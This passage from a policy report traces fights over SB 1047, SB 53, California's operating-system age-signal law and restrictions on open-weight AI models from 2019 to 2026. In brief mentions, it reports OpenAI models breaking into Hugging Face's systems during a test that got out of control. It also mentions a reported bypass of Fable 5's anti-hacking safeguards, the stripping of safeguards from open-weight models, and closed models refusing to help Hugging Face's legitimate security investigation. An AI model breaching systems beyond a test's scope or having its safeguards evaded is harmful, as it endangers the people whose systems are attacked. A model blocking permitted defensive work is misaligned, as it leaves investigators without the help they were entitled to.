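The August changes reduced this problem but did not remove it. "Reasonable care" is a lower standard than a guarantee. The final text also excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Read literally, its definition of a derivative even left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, though that looks like a drafting slip, because the safety plan still had to deal with every kind of modification.

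Under SB 1047, a developer could have published a large open-weight model after completing the paperwork if tests showed that it gave no real help with mass killing or sabotage. If a model did give such help, a company selling access through its own servers could have relied on filters and monitoring, but a company publishing the weights could not. The bill would therefore have favoured closed models in the dangerous cases, as Andreessen Horowitz charged, though many supporters would have considered that its purpose.

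Companies might also have held back harmless models. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote to Newsom that open developers rely on models trained by large organisations, which would find it "far too risky" to publish them. GitHub's deletion of the Tornado Cash code suggests that such caution is realistic. Meta probably had the most at stake, because its Llama models were free to download and already approached the threshold.

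The claim that the bill would apply to hobbyists was false. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, but the June text already defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model, or fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The firm also warned that many startups had raised well over $100 million for training. The bill's $100 million threshold counted only the computing cost of a single model, so a startup could raise that much without reaching it.

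### Regulating models or their uses

Ng called it a fundamental mistake to regulate a technology instead of its applications. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face similarly argued that the maker of a word processor cannot promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. On this view, the state should punish fraud, fake pornography and attacks, and leave general-purpose tools alone.

The bill did regulate the models, so no amendment could have met this objection without turning it into a different bill. The disagreement is about policy, mainly whether punishing users after the fact works for the harms in question. It works fairly well for most crimes, since a person who uses an AI model to defraud a customer has money and other things to lose. Wiener's supporters were worried about mass killing. Astral Codex Ten asks whether, if al-Qaeda fine-tuned a Meta model for terrorism, California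 should regulate al-Qaeda and not Meta.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that making biological weapons and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes. But a law that deters ordinary criminals does little to stop people who are willing to die, and convicting someone for starting a pandemic doesn't undo it. The objection to regulating models is stronger if one doubts that AI will add much to what terrorists can already do, as many opponents did. Ng, for example, dismissed the danger as science fiction.

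### Who fought the bill

In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, written after the veto, Ng thanked the people who had done most to defeat the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had "organized significant community efforts". Li and her institute at Stanford had connected with politicians, and Garry Tan had organised Y Combinator against the bill. Y Combinator would also sign the 2026 letter on open models. Ng credited Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, with speaking up for openness. He also thanked the investors Marc Andreessen and Roelof Botha, and Chris Lengerich, who had published a legal analysis of the bill.

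Most of these people had money in AI companies or worked for them, and Li had founded a startup that Andreessen Horowitz backed. The signatories of the *Open Letter* were a more mixed group, but roughly half signed as founders, senior executives or investors. Seven worked for Black Forest Labs, which publishes image models, and at least three for Andreessen Horowitz or its cryptocurrency arm.

Other signatories had a clearer connection to open source. Aaron Gokaslan, a doctoral student, had helped create OpenWebText, a free collection of training text. The director of Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web and gives the data away, also signed, as did the president of a French Linux users' group. Three Berkeley professors headed the list, and one of them, Joseph Gonzalez, wrote that the bill would kill the open development that research needs, including safety research. So people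 without an obvious financial interest shared the concern, but investors and companies largely ran the campaign that took it to the governor.

OpenAI, Meta and Google also opposed the bill, as did trade associations such as the California Chamber of Commerce, which called its restrictions "unworkable" (CalChamber 2024). This opposition makes it hard to believe the charge, repeated by several signatories, that large AI companies had designed the bill to crush small competitors. Elon Musk's xAI did support the bill, and Anthropic came to support it after the amendments.

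It is unclear how much either side spent on lobbying. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, suggests that Governor Newsom's rich friends may have mattered more than Andreessen Horowitz's public campaign. One of them, the investor Ron Conway, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. The donation is grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that Newsom returned the favour. Opponents of the bill made a similar accusation, that billionaires worried about AI had paid for it.

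### Leaving and suing

None of the bill's well-known opponents seems to have said they would break the law if it passed. They spoke of moving, suing or publishing less, which count as withdrawal and lawful opposition in the terms used for the earlier cases.

Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, which modifies and releases open-weight models, told Newsom that his company had begun moving its offices out of California. He compared the bill to the encryption controls of the 1990s, but said that moving to another state is much easier than moving to another country. Other signatories predicted that startups would leave. Ng expected some developers to stop releasing their most advanced products.

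Andreessen Horowitz predicted lawsuits, arguing that the bill unconstitutionally burdened interstate trade, that parts of it were too vague to enforce, and that a state cannot govern conduct outside its borders. The firm concluded that developers could therefore escape the bill by leaving California, though Wiener had said they couldn't. If the firm was right, a company that left could have trained its models in Texas and lawfully kept publishing them to Californians.

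The absence of defiance is weak evidence of how developers would react to a ban. Only a few companies trained models on the scale that the bill covered, and they had offices, shareholders and lawyers, while hobbyists had nothing to disobey. Announcing plans to break the law would also have been a poor tactic while asking the governor for a veto. People defied the DVD rules and the Tornado Cash sanctions after officials had acted, when lobbying could no longer prevent the rules.

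### The poll, the votes and the veto

Opponents published a poll that Astral Codex Ten calls biased. Supporters responded with a poll whose wording people from both sides wrote together, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25. Democrats, Republicans and technology workers all backed it strongly. Most respondents had probably given the subject little thought before they were asked, so the result shows a leaning towards safety rules more than a settled opinion about this bill. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the campaign against the bill spoke for the public.

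The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Astral Codex Ten's counts differ by a vote or so each way. Only one senator had voted no in May, so opposition in the Senate grew even as Wiener made concessions. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it.

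In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models might give people a "false sense of security", since smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

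Newsom never mentioned open source in his veto message. He complained that the bill ignored whether AI was used in high-risk settings, which is close to Ng's argument for regulating applications, so that part of the campaign may have influenced him. But his point that small models could also be dangerous ran against the campaign, which had demanded guarantees that small developers would be left alone. Astral Codex Ten doubts that anybody opposed the bill for being too narrow, and reads the message as cover for a favour to donors. A governor with presidential ambitions might also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with an industry that pays a good share of California's taxes, regardless of his donors.

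### SB 53

SB 53, the bill that followed SB 1047, was milder, although some of SB 1047's disappointed supporters had warned that the industry would never see a milder bill. Newsom appointed a group of experts that included Li, and their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener built SB 53 around disclosure, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

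SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and put its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require a shutdown capability or outside audits, impose special liability for what happens after a release, or ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

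It therefore left out nearly everything that open developers had attacked, which is probably the main reason it met less resistance. By then the largest companies were also publishing their own safety frameworks, so the new duties added little to what they already did. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. Some trade associations still objected, mostly arguing that the federal government should set AI rules, but there was no campaign like the one in 2024. A company that publishes model weights in California has to disclose how it assessed their dangers, but may publish the weights even if the assessment is unfavorable.

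## California's age-signal law: open-source operating systems face a mandate

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a child-safety law unrelated to AI that affects many more open-source developers than SB 53 does. AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires operating systems to ask the age of a device's user and pass the answer to apps. It passed 76–0 in the Assembly and 38–0 in the Senate, according to Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in the spring of 2026 volunteers, small firms and large companies were all deciding how to respond to the same requirement. Their responses show how much developers differ, which a case with a single defendant can't show.

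### What the law requires

An operating system is the basic software that runs a computer and its programs. Windows and Apple's iOS each belong to one company, while many groups publish their own versions of Linux, known as distributions. Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu are among the best known.

When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system must ask an adult for the birth date or age of the device's main user. It then places the user in one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. App developers must request the bracket when a user downloads and opens their app. The law then treats them as knowing the user's bracket, so they can't claim they didn't know a user was a child.

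Nobody checks the stated age. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), an analysis of a later amending bill, presents the system as the least intrusive option because identity checks would make people send sensitive documents to perhaps dozens of platforms, and face scans work worst around the ages that matter most.

Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $2,500 per affected child if a violation is negligent and $7,500 if it is intentional.

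The law counts anyone who "develops, licenses, or controls" operating system software as a provider. EFF's *A.B. 1856* (2026), a letter to Buffy Wicks, the Assembly member who wrote the law, explains why volunteer projects would struggle to comply. They have little or no revenue and no lawyers. Most have no central user accounts because people just download the software, and some avoid collecting personal data on principle. EFF wrote that these projects would have to rebuild their software to track ages or risk fines that could cripple them.

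EFF probably overstated the engineering work, at least for the large distributions. Jef Spaleta, who leads the Fedora project, thought it might be enough to store the user's age in a new file on their machine when someone creates an account. The legal risk was harder to remove. A project that keeps no record of its users cannot know how many are children in California. If 100 of them were, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 for negligence and $750,000 for deliberate refusal.

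### Twelve entries in a tally

Ageless Linux, a project that announced it would not comply and distributes tools for removing age-collection features, published the fullest list of responses in spring 2026. Its twelve entries fall into the following groups, based on the five forms of resistance from the start of this report.

| Response | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful opposition | System76, maker of Pop!_OS | Its chief executive argued publicly against the laws |
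| Lawful workaround | None | |
| Withdrawal | MidnightBSD, DB48X | Barred Californians from using the software |
| Open disobedience | Ageless Linux | Declared that it would not comply |
| Quiet evasion | None listed | |
| Compliance | Kicksecure and Whonix (one entry) | One of their developers proposed a way to send the signal |
| Undecided | Debian, Fedora, Ubuntu | Debated, explored options or consulted lawyers |
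| No official position | Arch Linux, openSUSE, Red Hat, Valve | |

Other sources support several of these entries. Biometric Update's *California’s OS-based age verification law challenges open-source community* quotes the legal notice of DB48X, replacement software for programmable calculators. The notice says that DB48X is "probably an operating system under these laws" but "does not, cannot and will not implement age verification". The article also quotes Spaleta on Fedora's options and reports that Ubuntu was consulting lawyers. EFF's letter mentions a project that had blocked all Californians, evidently MidnightBSD, a small relative of the Unix systems from Berkeley. For MidnightBSD, Ageless Linux cites a newsletter instead of the licence itself, and it describes a ban on desktop use only.

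The entry for Kicksecure and Whonix, two security-focused systems, is the most doubtful. Ageless Linux labels them "complying", but the entry describes only a proposal by Aaron Rainbolt, one of their developers, for apps to request the age bracket over D-Bus, a messaging system that Linux programs already use to communicate. Neither project had shipped it. Because Ageless Linux is devoted to refusing the mandate, it may be quick to see compliance in other projects.

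When Ageless Linux drew up the tally, the law was not yet in force, so no one had broken it. Ageless Linux itself had only announced that it would disobey. The four silent entries are also hard to interpret, because some of these projects might have complied at the last minute and others might have ignored the law without saying so. Arch Linux may have thought the law required nothing of it, since its installer does not walk users through setting up an account.

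Companies and large projects were more cautious. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, said it had "no concrete plans on how, or even whether, Ubuntu will change". Red Hat and Valve, which makes the SteamOS gaming system, said nothing. More than thirty messages on Debian's mailing list led to neither a vote nor a statement from the project's leader.

The uncompromising positions came mostly from small projects with little to lose in California. MidnightBSD changed its licence to exclude Californians from 1 January 2027 and Brazilians from 17 March 2026, and threatened to add Colorado, Illinois and New York if they passed similar bills. Such a licence conflicts with the free-software rule that anyone may run a program for any purpose. MidnightBSD's withdrawal was not quite final, because it had also drafted a way to comply by storing the age in a file that only the machine's administrator could read.

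GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused system built on Android, isn't in the tally but also refused. Windows Central's *I knew Linux PCs would get a free pass* quotes its reply that if a region's rules kept devices running the system off the market there, "so be it". The project is refusing to comply but is prepared to withdraw from a region, and a government could tolerate the withdrawal more easily than the refusal.

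A project that wanted to comply also had to deal with objections from its own users. People on Whonix's forum, who had chosen the system for its privacy, called Rainbolt's proposal "a privacy disaster". They could leave, since anyone may publish a version of an open-source system without the feature they objected to.

Almost none of this opposition existed while the legislature was considering the bill. According to Ageless Linux, the Open Source Initiative, the Free Software Foundation, the Software Freedom Conservancy and the Linux Foundation filed no testimony or formal opposition to AB 1043. Opponents of SB 1047 campaigned for months before its final votes, but they had the support of investors and large companies.

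### The exemptions in Colorado and California

Colorado was considering a similar bill, SB26-051. Carl Richell, founder and chief executive of System76, a Colorado company that sells Linux computers, had argued that such laws were pointless because a child could run a simulated computer on the real one and set the user's age to 18 there. He hoped for repeal, but he also worked with Senator Matt Ball, one of the bill's authors, on an exemption. It's FOSS's *Linux is Getting a Free Pass on Age Verification in California* reports that Colorado settled the bill's text in May 2026.

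The Colorado bill exempts providers and developers whose licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software, as long as they don't prevent users from installing modified versions. That condition targets manufacturers that publish their code but lock their devices. The bill also does not cover code repositories, and it applies only to operating systems that come with an app store or whose makers run one. It takes effect on 1 July 2028.

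In California, Wicks had introduced an amending bill, AB 1856, on 11 February. The open-source exemption was added later, though some reports, including Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law*, date it to that day. The original bill responded to Newsom's signing statement, which had asked legislators to address complaints from streaming services and game companies about shared family accounts. The committee analysis for the 21 April hearing lists the film industry and two technology trade groups as opponents. Neither that analysis nor the one for 6 May, the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), mentions open-source developers.

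EFF's letter is dated 11 May. Three days later the Appropriations Committee, which Wicks chairs, voted 11–0 to amend and pass the bill, and the text of 18 May contained the exemption. A person or entity is not an operating system provider if it distributes the software under "license terms that permit a recipient to copy, redistribute, and modify" it. The Assembly passed the bill 68–1 later that month.

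EFF still opposed the bill because Wicks had also extended the age signal to browsers and websites. Senators removed that extension on 1 July, and EFF withdrew its opposition two weeks later. In *A.B. 1856*, Alajaji (2026) thanked Wicks on EFF's behalf for working in good faith but repeated that the underlying law raises constitutional problems. The Senate passed the bill 39–0 on 26 August, and the Assembly agreed to its changes 69–0 the next day (CyberInsider, 2026). Newsom signed it on 10 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), which reproduces the final text.

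The exemption covers most Linux distributions, but some cases are unclear. Valve distributes SteamOS, which is largely open source, together with its proprietary store. EFF pointed out in May that it is unclear how the law applies when a company builds an open system into a commercial product. Developers of open-source apps may still have to request the signal, because the exemption appears only in the definition of an operating system provider.

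### What moved the legislators

Announced defiance probably had little to do with it. The refusals and exclusions had drawn attention by March, but the official analyses from April and early May don't mention them. One early change may have been a partial response. By April the bill applied only to operating systems with an account setup feature, which would have exempted a calculator, but the April analysis doesn't link this change to any open-source complaint.

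The evidence that lobbying led to the exemption is better. The exemption appeared a week after EFF's letter, and EFF says that lawmakers "clearly responded" to it and to the wider open-source community. But EFF has a reason to claim credit because it seeks donations, and a week is very little time to draft a new clause, so work on the exemption may have begun before the letter.

California's drafters probably borrowed their exemption from Colorado and left out its condition about locked devices. The two clauses share nearly all their wording, and Colorado had settled its text earlier the same month. California's exemption refers to anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under an open licence. The word "application" makes little sense in a definition of operating system providers, and EFF asked legislators to clarify it, but it fits Colorado's exemption, which also covers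 app developers. If California did borrow the clause, Richell's work with one senator in Colorado did more for Debian and Fedora than any of the public refusals.

The original law was also carelessly drafted, which made the change easy. It defined "user" as a child, so read literally, no adult could be a user, and AB 1856 had to delete the definition. Its definition of a provider seems to have included Linux by oversight. EFF thought legislators had Apple, Google and Microsoft in mind, and exempting the volunteers left all three covered. An amending bill was already moving for reasons unrelated to Linux, and nobody seems to have lobbied against the exemption, so it carried almost no political risk for Wicks.

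Publicity from the refusals may have helped EFF and Richell to be heard, but the available evidence isn't enough to separate its effect from that of the lobbying. Ageless Linux won't need to disobey AB 1043 in January if its licence is as open as the licences of the systems it builds on, and MidnightBSD can drop its exclusion of Californians.

### A birth-date prompt and a ban on AI models

The exemption is the part of this episode least likely to be repeated under an AI software ban. California could exempt open-source systems because they were incidental to a law about phones and mainstream computers. If a ban on dangerous AI models exempted every model that people may copy, redistribute and modify, it would exempt the ones that governments find hardest to control after release. Legislators would have a strong reason to refuse such an exemption, and a campaign as modest as EFF's and Richell's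 would probably fail.

Refusing to comply was also unusually easy. A project could disobey AB 1043 by continuing to publish its existing software unchanged. Under a ban on releasing models, a developer would have to take a forbidden step and might face prison instead of a civil penalty. Enforcement was also doubtful because the state would have had to find out who had installed a free download. The Appropriations Committee's analysis allowed that the attorney general might bring no cases under the proposed browser and website rules. Ageless Linux's announcement is therefore weak evidence of how many people would take a serious legal risk.

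The range of responses is more informative, although an activist chose the twelve entries, so they are a poor sample. Companies waited and asked their lawyers, small projects refused or left, and one person started writing the feature. A stricter law would probably produce the same division between firms with assets in California and volunteers without any, but the proportions might be very different.

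The case also shows the limits of requiring a feature in software that anyone may change. If Fedora had added the age file, users could have deleted it, and Ageless Linux was already offering tools for this kind of change. Users can also remove safeguards from open-weight models, as Casper and colleagues found. This is one reason a government worried about such models might ban their release instead of requiring developers to include particular features.

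## Open-weight AI models: requests and threats to restrict release, 2019–2026

AI companies tried to limit the spread of their own models before any government did. OpenAI asked for caution in 2019, and Meta relied on licence terms in 2023. American politicians then threatened prison and sanctions over Chinese models, and in October 2026 China proposed an export ban. Nobody in these cases faced a law against publishing weights, so the cases show only how developers respond to requests, licences and threats.

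### Two answers to GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue any text a user typed. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights). OpenAI published only a version with 124 million because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It planned to release larger versions in stages and watch for misuse. But it had described its method in a paper, so anyone with enough computing power could try to build a copy.

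Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, used free computing time from Google to try to reproduce OpenAI's GPT-2, and in June 2019 he announced that he would publish the result. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In an essay called *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that he still doubted GPT-2 was very dangerous but worried about the precedent. Some later model would be dangerous, he argued, and the laboratory that withheld it would need to trust others not to release a copy immediately. No law or contract prevented him from publishing. He later tested his copy and found it considerably weaker than the original, so publishing it might have changed little.

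In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own replica of OpenAI's full-size GPT-2, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. They reasoned that many other people could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Gokaslan later signed the 2024 letter asking California Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047.

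OpenAI's request persuaded Leahy but still failed, because a single refusal was enough to put the model in circulation. But in 2020 Leahy helped found EleutherAI, which set out to build open equivalents of GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger next model, and published the weights. He has since campaigned for a halt to the development of superintelligence.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, which lets downloaders share pieces of a file with one another without a central server. Another user proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page.

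Meta sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the law the record companies had used against youtube-dl. GitHub removed a tool by the programmer Shawn Presser that downloaded the weights. Presser said he would contest the notice and questioned whether copyright covers model weights. The notices made the files harder to find on the big sites but did not affect the torrent. Nobody has publicly identified the leaker. The leak is a clear case of quiet evasion, though of a licence rather than a ban.

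University researchers who built on LLaMA were more careful. A Stanford team published the data and code for its modified version, Alpaca, but held back the weights. Vicuna's developers, who had also modified LLaMA, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, which were useless without the originals. This was a lawful workaround, like the PGP books, although by then anyone willing to break Meta's terms could download the originals.

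In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised Meta's weak precautions in a letter to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. But in July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download, with permission for most commercial uses. The leak of the earlier LLaMA model's weights had shown how much outsiders would do with them, but Meta also had a business reason to give away what its rivals were selling, so it is hard to say how much the leak contributed to the decision.

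### Hawley's import ban

Hawley went further on 29 January 2025, days after the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 alarmed American investors. He introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, as well as joint research and American investment there. According to press reports, the maximum penalties were 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a person, and a $100 million fine for a company. The bill did not mention downloading, but critics pointed out that "import" could easily cover it.

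The bill did not stop American companies from working with R1. On the day Hawley introduced it, Microsoft added R1 to the catalogue of models on its cloud service. Hugging Face was already running a public project to rebuild the training code that DeepSeek had not released. In February the search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. None of this was defiance, because the bill was not law and was unlikely to become law. It seems never to have come to a vote.

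The Biden administration had taken a narrower approach that same month, issuing a rule that controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled and had never published their weights. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter contained no details, but the company's understanding was that officials believed they had learned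 of a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping hackers.

Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everybody the same day. It objected that other public models could find the same minor software flaws, and that the same standard, applied to all companies, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The case was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order for voluntary testing of frontier models, and the section on testing expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing.

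The department withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick writing that exporters no longer needed a licence for either model. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July (Bove 2026, in Fortune), 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

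An order like this works only if the company can cut off its customers' access. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the department would have had to persuade every foreign user to delete it. Some users quickly reached the same conclusion.

### Users look for models that nobody can switch off

An AFP report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn said users were growing more interested in open models after the order. Haitham Mengad, who runs a music startup, said losing Fable had made him realise "it's almost like a drug", and that the episode had made open source look like an alternative. OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, its newest model, which gave others reason to worry. Companies promoted alternatives. Lawfare reports that the Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls", and that Palantir, an American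 defence contractor, urged customers around the world to use open weights so they could "control their fate".

Usage figures are weaker evidence that the order drove people away. AFP reported that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55 per cent to 33 per cent between January and June. But the order came in mid-June, so most of the fall must have had another cause. Price is the obvious candidate. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report that found American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

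By August, 60 per cent of the American traffic on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run a model on their own machines, which understates the use of open weights, and customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which overstates it.

A few users talked openly about preparing for a ban. On Nvidia's forum for owners of the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for running AI models, a user started a thread called *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6* and asked how to prepare for restrictions on Hugging Face. The user suggested that it was time for a Pirate Bay for models, referring to the file-sharing site that has survived two decades of lawsuits. Others discussed hard drives, copies in a second location and the risk of stored files decaying. One later reported that a torrent search site for language models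 was working.

Several people in the same thread found this silly. One told the others to take it to Reddit, and another said he would be surprised if the government tried anything, because it could not really restrict open models. A third wrote that legislators had already voted on a law with prison terms of up to 20 years for using Chinese models, apparently misremembering Hawley's bill.

The thread is a small, self-selected sample of people who had bought special hardware to run models at home. Copying a lawful download is legal, and several participants had an ordinary reason to do it, since companies sometimes delete their own models. According to one post, Microsoft had recently removed two. If possession became illegal, though, these backups would already exist, and their owners would break the law just by keeping quiet about them.

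### Kimi K3 and the threat of sanctions

In mid-July the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on the 27th. The Artificial Analysis index, which combines many tests, ranked it third in the world. Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the best closed models.

American officials responded within a week. On 21 July the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could sanction foreign companies that stole from American ones by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, then accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said it seemed certain that the administration would put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a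 licence. The Commerce Department had already considered listing several Chinese AI laboratories in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and Nathan Lambert, a researcher who advocates open models, were among those who doubted that distillation explained how good Kimi K3 was, though they agreed on little else. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, added that Fable 5, the model Moonshot had supposedly distilled, had been available too briefly for Moonshot to learn much from it.

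Hugging Face had just given defenders of open weights a useful example. That month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that got out of control. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own hardware. The model, which a ban on Chinese models would have made unavailable, helped staff work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days.

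The government also contradicted itself abroad. On 24 July the United States joined 20 other Pacific economies in a statement endorsing the development of open-source AI with strong security, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research.

### "Open Weights and American AI Leadership"

Lambert had begun arguing in public a month earlier. A week after the Anthropic order, Lambert and Xu (2026) wrote in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* that it might be the first of many and that the next could hit open source. They said open models were the only counterweight to the "duopoly" of Anthropic and OpenAI, and that restrictions would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Their safety argument was less convincing because it relied on a programmers' saying about source code, that many eyes make bugs easy to find. People cannot read weights that way, although researchers can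 test and alter an open model more freely than a closed one. Lambert and Xu had offered the article to many newspapers and magazines, which all turned it down.

On 24 July, Nvidia organised a letter that Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces in full. The signatories admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they wrote that "the right response to this risk is not to prohibit open weights", since defenders against AI-assisted hacking need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked the US government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to avoid "premature restrictions", and to keep laws against stealing from closed models narrow enough that ordinary distillation stays legal.

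Twenty-five organisations signed at first. IT-Online printed a list of 77 names a few days later, and Microsoft counted more than 270 by 3 August, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Many of the campaigners against SB 1047 signed, including Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Hugging Face, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Nous Research. The Linux Foundation, which had stayed out of the argument over California's age-signal law, also signed.

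Most signatories were companies, and many would profit from open-weight models no matter who made them. Nvidia sells the chips that run the models, while Microsoft, Amazon and many smaller firms rent out the machines. No volunteer Linux distribution is among the signatories.

The intermediaries that would have to carry out a ban are well represented among the signatories. They include Hugging Face, GitHub and Cloudflare, which helps keep a large part of the web online. Their signatures show that they would lobby and perhaps sue before a ban took effect, but are very little evidence of what they would do once it was in force. GitHub's record with Tornado Cash suggests they would start deleting files.

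OpenAI and Google did not sign on the first day. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as jointly warning policymakers about powerful open weights. However, an OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness". According to Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), Ball had just called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning they discourage companies from investing in better ones.

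Masnick wrote that their absence quickly became the story. Both companies signed over the weekend. IT-Online's article still describes OpenAI as lobbying for more restrictions, even though it lists OpenAI among the signatories.

The companies gave up little by signing. The letter opposed only "premature" limits, so OpenAI could keep asking for national rules, and OpenAI had already published gpt-oss-120b itself. The episode shows that AI companies care what developers think of them, as Adobe did during the protests over Dmitry Sklyarov's arrest.

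### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who accused it of using safety as an excuse to protect its business. The company has never released an open-weight model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and called such models a public good as long as they lack dangerous capabilities. His first main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States and use it for conquest or repression. He argued that this risk did not depend on whether the model was open, and that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret. His second was that somebody would misuse a model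 for cyberattacks or biological weapons. He agreed that open weights made this more likely, but argued that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

He proposed that the United States take three other measures: keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and stop the smuggling, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He refused to sign because he disputed the claim that open models help defenders more than attackers. In biology he thought the reverse was likely, because an attacker might need only a capable model and widely available materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years.

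Masnick's headline goes on to accuse Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". This is an exaggeration, since most open models would pass the tests Amodei proposed and he would exempt less capable ones. But the third measure could still become a ban on any open model that failed its tests, and opponents of SB 1047 had raised a similar concern about that bill's rule on unreasonable risk. Amodei wanted the tests to determine how risky open models are, and suggested that new training methods might make them safer.

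The industry's employees were also less united than the letter suggested. On 28 July a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the American government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. According to the programmer Willison, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed it. Some worked for OpenAI, Google and Meta, which had just signed the letter against restricting open weights. The two positions are compatible, since a person can want frontier training to slow down and existing models to stay free. Together they suggest that a halt to large training runs would have more support among AI developers than a ban on sharing files.

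### American policy in December 2026

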